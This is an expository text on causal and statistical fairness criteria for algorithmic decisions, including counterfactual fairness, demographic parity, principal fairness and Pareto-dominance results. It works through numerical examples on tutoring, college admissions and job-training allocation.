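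| Criteria | What they vary | What they need besides the records |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Individual fairness | Nothing | A measure of similarity for the task |
| Counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness | The decision | Unconfoundedness, and usually monotonicity for principal fairness |
| Counterfactual fairness | The person's group | A model of how the group affects the features |

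A criterion that uses fewer inputs is easier to check, but it cannot distinguish between situations that differ only in an input it leaves out. For example, if women have lower recorded wages, a test of demographic parity gives the same result whether or not employers underpaid them.

### A girl whom discrimination has held back

Coston and colleagues use an example to explain why they vary the decision rather than the group. A girl is likely to fail an exam because her parents or earlier teachers did not give her the support they would have given a boy. If the school treats her as if she had been a boy all along, it may conclude that she needs no tutor. Coston and colleagues think the school must give her one to correct the discrimination.

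Suppose the girl, Clara, is in a year with 100 girls and 100 boys. Without a tutor, 40 girls and 20 boys would fail the exam. Of those 40 girls, 20, including Clara, would have passed as boys, and the other 20 would have failed either way. All 20 of those boys would also have failed as girls, as would 20 of the boys who would pass without a tutor. Any student with a tutor would pass. The school knows all this, has 30 tutoring places, and holds a lottery for them among the students who qualify.

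| Who qualifies | Girls' places, on average | Boys' places, on average | Clara's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who would have failed as a boy (counterfactually fair) | 15 | 15 | None |
| Anyone who would have failed as a girl (counterfactually fair) | 15 | 15 | 3 in 8 |
| Anyone who would fail without a tutor, with half the places for each sex (demographic parity) | 15 | 15 | 3 in 8 |
| Anyone who would fail without a tutor (counterfactual equalized odds) | 20 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

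The first two rules are counterfactually fair because each student would have had the same chance if they had been the other sex. The first rule confirms Coston and colleagues' worry. The second gives a quarter of the places to boys who would pass anyway, but it also gives Clara a chance. Counterfactual fairness therefore does not always refuse her the tutor. Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the criterion restricts only the information a prediction may use. For example, a counterfactually fair score can be a weighted sum of the results a person would have had in each group.

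Counterfactual equalized odds uses Y⁰, so Clara counts as in need because she would fail without a tutor, whatever the reason. The criterion requires only that girls and boys with the same need get tutors at equal rates. Without the lottery, the school could satisfy it by giving the girls' 20 places either to Clara and the other girls whom discrimination held back, or to the 20 girls who would have failed even without discrimination. Principal fairness would also allow either choice here, since the tutor helps everyone who would otherwise fail. If Clara's parents stopped her from studying even with a tutor, she would fail either way, and principal fairness would compare her only with boys who would also fail with or without a tutor.

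Demographic parity divides the places equally between girls and boys, although twice as many girls need one. As Hardt and colleagues' objection implies, it also does not require the girls' places to go to girls who need them.

The implications of individual fairness depend on how similarity is measured. If two students are alike when both would fail without help, Clara gets the same chance of a tutor as every boy in need. If they are alike when they have the same ability, leaving aside the effect of discrimination on their results, Clara is like a boy who will pass, and the school can turn both away. Dwork and colleagues discuss such an adjustment for affirmative action. It would treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of other groups, on the ground that unequal resources left some of their potential undeveloped and so not visible in their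 results. This would improve Clara's chances of a university place but reduce her chances of a tutor.

Counterfactual fairness has the same two-sided effect. Silva discusses a law-school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. Suppose she has the same grade as an applicant without the disability. A fair score that combines the grades each applicant would have had with and without the disability ranks her at least as high as the other applicant. This helps her win a place, whereas a similar correction moved Anna down the queue for training.

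Silva also notes that the disadvantage usually continues after admission, so even with the correction the applicant may be more likely to fail the course. He suggests that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for instance by making it easy to transfer to a programme that suits the student better.

### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

Both counterfactually fair rules gave girls and boys the same number of places. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this holds in general and that the reverse is nearly true.

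In the causal models that researchers use in practice, nothing influences both a person's group and her hidden traits, so the traits have the same distribution in every group. A counterfactually fair prediction depends on these traits and would be the same if the person's group were different, so the predictions also have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.

Conversely, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one with the same predictions by adding a causal model. The model treats the original predictor's output as the person's hidden trait, and the new predictor reports that trait. Demographic parity makes the trait independent of the group, as a hidden trait should be. Changing a person's group in the model leaves the trait unchanged, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

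If counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, building a causal model is hard to justify. Rosenblatt and Witter compared Kusner and colleagues' law-school predictors, Fair K and Fair Add, with two simple methods that rank each student within their own group and assign the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. The simple methods had errors of about 0.92, compared with 0.936 for Fair K. Fair Add had a smaller error, 0.908, but did not satisfy demographic parity.

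Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, accepts that the basic form of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when nothing influences both the group and the features. He rejects the reverse with a counterexample. Suppose that women's wages follow one bell curve and men's another, and that a job centre scores people by how many standard deviations they earn above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But counterfactual fairness also requires that each person would have had the same standing in the other group.

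Whether Anna would keep the same score as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the wage a person would earn as a woman and the wage the same person would earn as a man. If she earns one standard deviation more than the average woman, then as a man she would earn, on average, ρ standard deviations more than the average man, with a spread of √(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 1, her score stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, it falls to 0.5 on average and could be well above or below that. Nobody can estimate ρ, because nobody earns both wages. In the earlier example, where employers reward assertiveness in men and penalize it in women, ρ is −1 for years of work. The corrected score there satisfied demographic parity under both causal models but counterfactual fairness under only one.

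According to Silva, the mistake is to treat a mathematical construct as a cause. Calling a predictor's output a hidden trait does not mean that the output would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that, once the causal model is fixed, a predictor with demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair. Their theorem applies when one may choose the model afterwards. It does not make the criteria equivalent, but it should worry auditors, because a vendor who supplies his own causal model can present any predictor with demographic parity as counterfactually fair. Some later work, including *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), still treats the equivalence as established.

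Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but this can fail when something influences both the group and the features. In Rho and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS, for example, the scores could be counterfactually fair without demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the implication holds for the Berkeley admissions when there is no such influence. Berkeley then fails the basic criterion because of its overall gap in admission rates, and can pass only the path-specific version, which allows differences that arise from the choice of department.

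Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that demographic parity is only one of the group criteria that counterfactual fairness can match. The match depends on how bias entered the data:

- If the group affects how outcomes are recorded, for instance because the police record more of one group's crimes, counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity.
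- If the group and the outcome both affect who is in the data, it matches equalized odds. Their example is a set of laboratory results, where both wealth and illness make a test more likely.
- If the group and the features both affect who is in the data, as with a bank's customers, it matches predictive parity.

They checked this on census data by adding an artificial group and each kind of bias in turn. In each case, the counterfactually fair predictor met the matching criterion to within 0.004. Its demographic parity gap was 0.0005 under the first kind of bias, but 0.13 and 0.14 under the other two.

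These matches hold only if the group has no effect on the true outcome, which excludes Clara's case, since discrimination would cause her to fail. They also require that no effects cancel exactly, which excludes scores like Silva's, where subtracting the group average offsets the group's effect on wages.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove an exact equivalence with a stricter form of demographic parity. Let V be a background variable, such as a student's ability. Under their assumptions a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if, for every y and v,

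P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = 1).

Students of the same ability, V, must have the same distribution of predictions in each group. The proof assumes that V is unrelated to the group and can be calculated exactly from the features and the group. It also assumes that chance influences on the features are redrawn in the counterfactual. To find out what would have happened to a girl had she been a boy, one keeps her V and draws new features at random from boys with the same V. Her counterfactual then describes boys of her ability, so the criterion compares two sets of people instead of one person with herself.

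Averaging conditional demographic parity over V gives ordinary demographic parity, but ordinary parity does not imply the conditional version. In a simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, a feature X rose with V in one group and fell with it in the other. A method for ordinary parity matched people with high X across the two groups, although their values of V were very different. The method removed the overall gap but left a quarter of the original violation of counterfactual fairness.

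On the law-school data, the difference was smaller when V was estimated from Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model. The ordinary method removed 91% of the violation and the new method 99%, with almost the same error. When a neural network estimated V, the ordinary method made the violation nearly 17 times as large. The new method reduced it to 20% of its original size but left 77% of the gap in ordinary parity. That gap should have shrunk as well if the estimated V had been unrelated to race, so this estimate probably violated that assumption.

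### Equal rates and unequal treatment

Principal fairness also compares groups among people who are alike in a way that can't be observed. Like individual fairness, it is motivated by the idea that similar people should be treated alike, and Imai and Jiang count people as similar if the decision would affect them in the same way. But their criterion applies only to groups. In their bail example, individual fairness with the same definition of similarity would give every safe arrestee the same chance of release. Principal fairness would hold even if the judge detained every safe arrestee from one district and none from the others, as long as the detention rates for the two groups matched.

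Another of their examples shows that equal detention rates across groups don't guarantee equal treatment of individuals. People have a feature X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone with X = x has probability x of belonging to group 1. X and group membership are unrelated to the stratum. Suppose the judge detains people in group 1 if X is at least 0.8 and people in group 0 if X is at least 0.4. People in group 1 tend to have higher X, so the judge detains 36% of each group in every stratum, and principal fairness holds. Yet the 40% of arrestees with X between 0.4 and 0.8 would have got the opposite decision had they been in the other group.

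If the judge instead uses the threshold of 0.4 for everyone, no decision depends on group, and counterfactual fairness holds. But the judge then detains 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0 in every stratum, using a feature that does not predict crime, so each rule passes one test and is plainly unfair by the other.

Equal group rates also don't show who within a group benefits. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that meets demographic parity, but the only women it admits are those who faced few barriers. Dwork and colleagues describe a recruiter who looks for talent among economics students, when one group steers its most talented students into science and the other steers them into finance. The recruiter can hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the best candidates in the first. Counterfactual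 fairness does not determine who benefits either. In Rosenblatt and Witter's test, Fair K and the simple methods both satisfied demographic parity but ranked a sample of 40 black men in very different orders.

Individual fairness has the opposite weakness, because it can permit large gaps between groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap it allows is the *earthmover distance* between the groups. This is the least average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make their distribution match the other's. In Clara's school, suppose two students are 0 apart if both would fail or both would pass without a tutor, and 1 apart otherwise. Without a tutor, 40% of girls and 20% of boys would fail, so one would have to move a fifth of the girls by a distance of 1. The shares of girls and boys with a tutor may therefore differ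 by up to 20 percentage points.

Where such a gap is unacceptable, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring demographic parity and applying the similarity condition strictly only within each group. Clara would then have the same chance as any other girl in need, but half the chance of a boy in need.

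## What happens to a policy that must satisfy a causal criterion

An institution that adopts a fairness criterion as a rule gives up every policy that breaks it. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what the institution loses. Their example is a college that can admit half of its 100,000 simulated applicants. About a third of the applicants belong to a racial group that the college wants to see better represented, here called the target group.

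The applicants are simulated using invented equations. Race affects educational opportunities, opportunities affect preparation, and opportunities and preparation both affect the score on an entrance test. The equations imply an average score of 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. The college sees only race and test score. Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, meaning that the applicant graduates from this college or another. An applicant with the target group's average preparation has a 50% chance of graduating if admitted and 38% if rejected. With the other group's average preparation, the chances are 73% and 62%.

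The college values the admission of an applicant with features x at

u(x) = P(Y¹ = 1 | X = x) + λ × (1 for the target group, 0 for the other).

With λ = ¼, the value used in the simulation, a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating counts as much as an applicant outside the group with a 75% chance. Admissions committee members may disagree about λ, since some care more about diversity than others.

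### Pareto dominance

No single policy is best for every λ, but every decision-maker agrees that some policies are worse than others. One policy *Pareto dominates* another if it stays within the budget, no decision-maker likes it less, and at least one likes it more. It *strongly* dominates the other if every decision-maker likes it more. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto frontier*.

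Suppose the college admitted people by lottery. About 16,700 of its 50,000 places would go to the target group. The college could instead give 17,000 places to the highest scorers in the target group and 33,000 to the highest scorers in the other group. That class would be more diverse and contain more future graduates, so this policy strongly dominates the lottery.

Every policy on the frontier sets a threshold for each group and admits the applicants above it. If a policy rejected a target-group applicant with a 60% chance of graduating and admitted another with a 40% chance, the college could swap them without changing the diversity of the class, and everyone on the committee would approve. The two groups' thresholds can differ, depending on λ.

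Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy that satisfies each causal criterion. They used Y¹ because the college wants to know who would graduate if admitted. For each criterion, a different policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team, repeated the exercise in a longer study, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They mapped all the policies that satisfy each criterion, and none reached the frontier.

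### Two thresholds, three conditions

The general theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, path-specific fairness and *conditional principal fairness*, which compares people who have the same potential outcomes and share some chosen features. For almost every distribution of features and counterfactuals, every policy that satisfies one of these criteria has an alternative that strongly dominates it. "Almost every" is a technical term that allows exceptions, but they are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

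With two groups, a policy on the frontier has two thresholds to adjust. The budget imposes one condition on them, and counterfactual equalized odds adds two more, because the two groups' admission rates must match among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not.

An invented example shows the conflict. A college admits target-group applicants whose chance of graduating is at least 0.5. The number of applicants in this group falls linearly as the chance of graduating rises, reaching zero at a chance of 1. In the other group, chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

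| | Threshold | Admitted, of those who would graduate | Admitted, of those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | 0.50 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Other group, matched on graduates | 0.71 | 50% | 8.6% |
| Other group, matched on non-graduates | 0.65 | 58% | 12.5% |

Each threshold for the other group equalizes only one rate. In this example, the only thresholds that equalize both rates admit everyone or no one. Otherwise, to satisfy the criterion, the college has to pass over stronger applicants for weaker ones in at least one group. If it keeps the target group's threshold at 0.5, it must admit 31.25 of every 100 applicants from the other group, of whom 25 would graduate. Admitting everyone in that group above 0.69 would fill the same number of places, and 26.4 would graduate. With 100 applicants in each group, the college could then move one place to a target-group applicant just below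 0.5 and lose about 0.2 graduates. It would still have more graduates than under the policy that satisfies the criterion, and a more diverse class.

For some distributions, a pair of thresholds satisfies every requirement, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that slight changes in the distribution can undo this coincidence. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates ties one group's threshold to the other's, and the budget then fixes both. If slightly more of the target group's future non-graduates score above their threshold and slightly fewer of the other group's do, with total admissions unchanged, the thresholds must stay the same, but the admission rates among non-graduates are no longer equal.

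This argument does not depend on potential outcomes, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary equalized odds. Demographic parity and counterfactual predictive parity each add only one condition beyond the budget, so a policy on the frontier can sometimes meet them. Counterfactual predictive parity still fails in the admissions example, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating.

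The theorem establishes that there is a loss, but not how large it is, and it concerns exact equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that the spirit of their critique extends to approximate criteria, but in the example above a small tolerance removes the conflict. If the college accepted gaps of up to five percentage points, the limit that Mishler and colleagues set in their COMPAS analysis, it could use thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The gaps would be 1 and 3.5 points, and the policy would be on the frontier. Groups that differ more would need a larger tolerance.

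*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures the effect of imposing causal criteria one causal path at a time. For each path from group to prediction, it compares how much blocking the path reduces disparity with how much it reduces accuracy. Across a range of real datasets, fairness and utility were almost always in tension.

### When the criterion requires a lottery

Counterfactual fairness can restrict the college much more severely. In the simulation, both counterfactual fairness and the path-specific version that blocks the route through educational opportunities to test scores leave only one kind of policy, which gives every applicant the same chance. The proof has four steps:

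1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Say these are applicants from the other group with a score of 70, and their chance is 90%.
2. If they had belonged to the target group, their scores would have varied, because race does not affect everyone equally. The criterion requires that their average chance would still have been 90%.
3. Nobody's chance exceeds 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every score they might have had also carries a 90% chance. If they might have had any score at all, then everyone in the target group has a 90% chance.
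4. Now take any applicant from the other group, however low her score. In the target group her chance would have been 90%, so it must be 90% in reality.

Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, which can be at most 50% if the college has places for half of the applicants. If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, the criterion would allow it to select by age but still not by test score.

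The third step fails if an applicant's record determines what her score would have been in the other group. In the simplest case, the effect is constant. For example, belonging to the target group might lower every member's score by nine points. The college can then satisfy the criterion without a lottery by setting that group's threshold nine points lower. The effect was also constant in Anna's case. Being a woman raised every woman's risk score by exactly 0.2, so subtracting 0.2 was enough.

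Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant effects to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ from person to person. Silva also treats a constant effect as a strong assumption. Even an experiment could not confirm it, as with the rival models of Anna's career. So nobody can learn from data whether the criterion allows selection by test score or requires a lottery.

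The set of policies that exact counterfactual fairness allows can also change abruptly. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in each group, and the correlation between a person's score in one group and the score she would have had in the other is 0.99. If the college admitted the top half of each group, only about 4.5% of applicants would have got a different decision in the other group. Exact counterfactual fairness still forbids this policy and allows only the lottery, but at a correlation of 1 it would allow the policy. An auditor could avoid this jump by accepting small violations, but would have to decide how large a violation to accept.

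### Decisions or predictions

Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criteria to decisions, and note that the literature often blurs decisions with predictions. Silva, writing about misunderstandings of counterfactual fairness in general, argues that the two need separate treatment. A college can predict each applicant's first-year grades in a counterfactually fair way and then choose a class with other aims, such as a minimum intake from poorer families. Because places are limited, one applicant's admission affects another's. He says that the original criterion was not designed for such cases. A coin flip satisfies the criterion, but in his view the designer chooses among the predictors it permits. He admits that the abstract of the original paper used the word "decision" loosely.

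The dominance theorem concerns final decisions, so it has less force against a criterion applied only to a predictor. A college with a predictor that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds could still set any thresholds. But separate thresholds would generally eliminate the equal decision rates that led Mishler and colleagues to choose that criterion. Principal fairness does not avoid the theorem in this way, because Imai and Jiang defined it for decisions.

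Applying the criterion to a predicted grade does not avoid the lottery result either. The four steps work for any number that the college calculates from race and test score, so under the same conditions a counterfactually fair prediction would have to be the same for everyone. To make fair predictions that differ between applicants, the college would need records that reveal more of the hidden traits, or a causal model that assumes something like a constant effect.

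### Who the "every decision-maker" is

The theorem covers classes of decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within a group. They may differ only in how they compare applicants across groups.

A committee could easily disagree about the ranking. The college's utility rises when it admits people who will graduate, including those who would have graduated anyway. In the simulation, admission raises the chance of graduating by 12 percentage points for an applicant with the target group's average preparation, but by only 3 points for one so well prepared that her chance is 95% if admitted. A member who wants admission to make the most difference would often prefer the first applicant. The theorem also holds for a committee made up entirely of such members. But if some members share the college's utility and others want admission to make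 the most difference, there may be no alternative policy that all of them prefer.

The class also excludes anyone who values the criterion for its own sake. A policy's utility is the sum of the values of the people it admits, so treating equally able people unequally does not lower it. In the example with two thresholds, a member might accept 1.4 fewer graduates per 100 applicants from the other group so that equally promising students have equal chances. She would be making a moral judgement with a known trade-off, and the theorem is not a reason for her to change it.

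*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes between treating a fairness constraint as an end in itself, to be imposed whatever the results, and treating it as a rule of thumb for reaching good outcomes. The paper considers both defensible in principle, but dominance is a serious objection only to the second, since a rule of thumb that reliably leads to worse outcomes has failed at its purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention an intermediate position, that fair procedures matter because they create trust, which improves later outcomes. The simulation does not include this effect.

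The law can also rule out the better policies. Those on the frontier use race to predict graduation and usually set a different threshold for each group, but in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. An American college therefore could not adopt these policies as they stand, though it could run the same analysis with another kind of diversity, such as economic background.

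One can reject the causal criteria without having to judge policies by welfare. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that seem morally different although race influences the output of both, concludes that neither statistical nor causal criteria capture the difference, and proposes a new counterfactual test. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) questions the utility function itself, which the dominance argument takes as given. It also includes a case in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems unfair, so its criticism of utility functions is not a defence of the causal constraints.

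### Choosing by consequences

Corbett-Davies and colleagues propose that institutions drop the constraints and compare policies directly by their costs and benefits. Their simplest case is diabetes screening, where there are enough tests for everyone. Using survey data on about 15,000 American adults from 2011 to 2018, they consider testing everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. This would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian patients at fairly high risk would miss a test and some white patients at low risk would have one they did not need.

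A second case is a programme of extra care for patients with complex needs. The data are synthetic, modelled on the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 black patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and the programme has room for 2% of the patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues first chose patients by their predicted chance of very high medical costs, then repeated the selection while requiring equal false negative rates for both races.

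| | Enrolled patients with high costs | Enrolled black patients |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

The constraint reduced the number of places for black patients by 92. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of those who did, and equalizing the miss rates meant raising the threshold for them. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern was reversed, and the constraint gave black patients more places. Its effect on a disadvantaged group therefore depends on how risk is distributed.

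The criterion in this case uses recorded outcomes, so the figures do not measure how much a policy loses by satisfying a causal one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also explain that the objective is a poor one. Among patients with the same predicted costs, Black patients are more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they have worse access to care. A policy judged by costs can therefore look efficient and still fail the sickest patients. They recommend predicting health instead or, better, ranking patients by how much the programme would improve their health. That ranking needs Y⁰ and Y¹, so causal reasoning remains essential even without causal fairness constraints.

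Other researchers have accepted the dominance result and looked for measures that avoid it. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) reuses the admissions example and proposes a measure that many different policies on the frontier satisfy perfectly. The committee can therefore satisfy the measure without adopting a dominated policy, but it must still choose among the policies on the frontier. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to training, where a model is on the frontier if no other model lowers one group's prediction error without raising another's. It finds that adding a fairness penalty can yield a model off this frontier, and searches for fair models on it instead.

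Someone still has to decide how much each objective counts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest treating this as a question of public policy, and point to surveys that asked Americans how programmes that allocate government benefits by algorithm should balance competing goals. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, defend criticizing fairness definitions on the basis of consequences, but doubt that consequentialism always provides a practical way to choose. A consequentialist has to settle whose welfare counts and how to add up different people's gains, while uncertain what a policy will cause.

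The choice of objectives matters as much as their weights. In the admissions example, the committee's objectives are the number of admitted students who graduate and the number of students admitted from the target group. If it set λ to zero, it would admit a larger share of the better-prepared group and raise that group's graduation rate more than the other's, so a policy on the frontier could widen the graduation gap between the groups.

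## The objection that a fair predictor does not show a policy reduces inequality

Like a policy on the Pareto frontier, a policy whose predictor satisfies a fairness criterion can widen a gap in outcomes. Zezulka and Genin argue from four premises that such criteria cannot rule this out:

1. Much research on algorithmic fairness starts from the worry that algorithms will reproduce or worsen social inequality. This is inequality in real goods, such as jobs.
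2. Fairness criteria for predictors describe the situation after training but before anyone uses the score.
3. Outcomes lie downstream of the score. The score influences a decision, and the decision influences the outcome.
4. The same score can serve policies with different, even opposite, effects on outcomes.

If these premises hold, no property of the score alone can show whether using it will narrow or widen a gap. That requires comparing the present gap with the one the new policy would probably produce, which Zezulka and Genin call prospective fairness. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) also ask how introducing an algorithm affects inequality. Zezulka and Genin claim only that due diligence includes forecasting how fairness constraints on predictions affect outcomes, not that such constraints always make matters worse.

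The second premise applies to causal criteria too. Counterfactual fairness concerns only how a person's group affects her score. Deployment lets the score affect the decision, and any effect on jobs comes after that. Zezulka and Genin grant that a model can still satisfy individual and causal criteria after deployment, since one that treats similar people alike will go on doing so. But they call these criteria "not probative" of whether an algorithm worsens inequality. Their 2023 paper also describes an algorithm's internal fairness properties as "at best, a proxy" for the relevant inequalities, which leaves room for some value as evidence.

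*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples, relevant to the third premise, of predictions that did not lead to the intended outcomes. In a pilot reported in 2009, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended a labour market programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. An observational study from 2023 suggests that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school has had little or no effect on their success. A fairness test of either tool's predictions would not have revealed these problems.

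The Flemish and Austrian plans for job centres illustrate the fourth premise. The Austrian model had a feature for care obligations that lowered the predicted chance of finding work, and it applied only to women. Its designers justified it as reflecting the "harsh reality" of who does the caring. Under a policy like the Flemish one, such a feature would move women with care duties up the queue, but under the Austrian plan they could lose support.

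In another example, judges in the United States use the same predictions of whether a defendant will miss a court date to decide about both detention and supervised release. Liu and colleagues point out that supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County but meant counselling and social services in a pilot in Queens. A high score can therefore lead to jail, surveillance or help, depending on the court.

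Greater accuracy does not settle the effect either. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study scores that rank people for scarce places. In their simulation, risk follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. With places for 5% of people, these assumptions imply that a perfectly accurate score selects about 2.9 times as many people from the higher-risk group as from the other. A score that correlates only 0.2 with risk within each group selects about 1.2 times as many, because its errors spread the places more evenly. Moon and colleagues derive that the ratio grows roughly as

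exp(t × ρ × Δ),

where t is the threshold for a place, ρ the accuracy of the ranking and Δ the difference between the group averages. They found the same pattern when they added noise to risk scores for 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and for American breast cancer patients. Their ratio measures whom the score selects, not what happens to these people afterwards. If the place is on a useful training course, the accurate score helps the higher-risk group. If the "place" is an investigation, the same score gives that group a heavier burden.

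### The part of a gap that a policy controls

Potential outcomes make it possible to separate what a policy does from what would have happened anyway. The equation for the recorded outcome can also take the form

Y = Y⁰ + D(Y¹ − Y⁰).

Averaging over everyone in group a gives

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | A = a) + E[D(Y¹ − Y⁰) | A = a],

where E stands for the average. The first term on the right is the baseline rate, and the second is the policy's contribution. A person without a place adds 0 to it, because her D is 0. A person with a place adds −1 if the training gets her into work, +1 if it keeps her out of work, and 0 if it makes no difference.

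The outcome gap is the difference between the two groups' rates, so it equals the gap in baseline rates plus the difference between the policy's contributions to those rates. Compared with no training, a policy narrows the gap if it lowers the rate by more percentage points in the worse-off group, unless the reduction is so large that it opens a gap at least as wide in the other direction. If the centre already trains some people, the comparison is between the old and new policies, and the baseline term cancels provided that the jobseekers and courses stay the same. The change in the gap then depends on who gets a place and how the place affects them, and a criterion for predictors constrains neither.

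### One predictor, several gaps

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A centre has 100 training places for two groups of 100 jobseekers each. Without training, 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would become long-term unemployed. In each group, the predictor flags 75% of these people and 25% of those who would find work anyway, so it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. It flags 45 + 10 = 55 people in the first group and 30 + 15 = 45 in the second, enough to fill the places. Training gets 80% of the people who would otherwise become long-term unemployed into work, whether or not the predictor flagged them, and makes no difference to anyone else.

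| Who gets training | Unemployed, first group | Unemployed, second group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 100 people chosen by lottery | 36 | 24 | 12 | 1.5 |
| The flagged | 24 | 16 | 8 | 1.5 |
| The unflagged | 48 | 32 | 16 | 1.5 |
| The flagged, if training works for only 20% of the first group's people in need | 51 | 16 | 35 | 3.2 |

Zezulka and Genin call policies that give priority to high-risk people dovish, and those that treat them as hopeless cases hawkish. Here the dovish policy is to train the flagged. It reaches 45 people in need in the first group and 30 in the second, and gets 36 and 24 of them into work. Training the unflagged, a crude version of the hawkish policy, reaches only 15 and 10 people in need. If the centre previously held a lottery, the dovish policy narrows the gap from 12 to 8, while the hawkish policy widens it to 16.

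In the last row, training works less well for the first group, perhaps because the course clashes with childcare. It reaches 45 people in need in that group, but only 9 of them find work. Both groups do better than they would without training, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 35.

The predictor passes counterfactual equalized odds in every row. The criterion depends only on Ŷ, Y⁰ and A, and no allocation of places changes any of these. Because its result is the same under every policy, the criterion cannot measure what a policy does, though this stability looked like an advantage in Mishler and Dalmasso's analysis. Zezulka and Genin make the same criticism of such criteria, which they describe as "still not testing the policy's effect on inequality".

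The ratio stays at 1.5 in the first four rows because training reduces unemployment by the same proportion in both groups. When training harms nobody, the number of unemployed people in a group is

need × (1 − coverage × success).

Need is the number of people with Y⁰ = 1, coverage is the share of them who get a place, and success is the share of these trainees whom the course gets into work. Because the predictor satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, coverage is equal across the groups whether the centre trains the flagged or the unflagged. If it trains the flagged, the bracket (1 − coverage × success) is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4 in both groups. If it trains the unflagged, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8 in both. In either case, dividing one group's number by the other's cancels the bracket and leaves 60/40.

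The phrase "not probative" is therefore slightly too strong for this criterion. If an auditor knows that the centre trains exactly the flagged people, that training works equally well in both groups and that it harms nobody, the criterion guarantees that the ratio stays the same and that the absolute gap shrinks if training works at all. But the auditor must learn these facts from elsewhere, because testing the predictor covers at most one of the three factors in the formula.

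The formula also implies that the ratio cannot fall if coverage and success are both equal across the groups. When success is equal, the centre can lower the ratio only by reaching a larger share of the people in need in the first group than in the second. Suppose better records let the centre identify 55 people in need in the first group and flag nobody else there, while its predictions for the second group stay the same. It still fills 100 places. With 80% success, 44 of the 55 find work, which leaves 16 people unemployed in each group. This closes the gap, but the predictor now fails counterfactual equalized odds, because its true positive rates are 92% and 75% and its false positive rates are 0% and 25%.

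### Criteria applied to decisions

When a criterion is applied to the decision instead of the predictor, the policy can affect whether the criterion is satisfied, but satisfying it still does not determine the gap. In the last row of the example, the centre trains exactly the flagged people, so its decisions satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. They also satisfy principal fairness if, within each group, the predictor flags 75% of the people in need whom training would help and 75% of those it would not help.

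The decisions can even satisfy benefit fairness. If the centre knows only each person's group and flag, it should expect that 53% of flagged people in the second group would get into work with a place but not without one. The same goes for 16% of flagged people in the first group, 15% of unflagged people in the second and 7% of unflagged people in the first. Filling the 100 places in this order selects exactly the flagged people, so the policy passes three causal criteria while the gap grows from 20 to 35.

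Imai and Jiang's bail example leads to a similar result without new assumptions. The judge's decisions in their table satisfy principal fairness. Releasing everyone or detaining everyone would also satisfy it, because either policy treats all strata alike.

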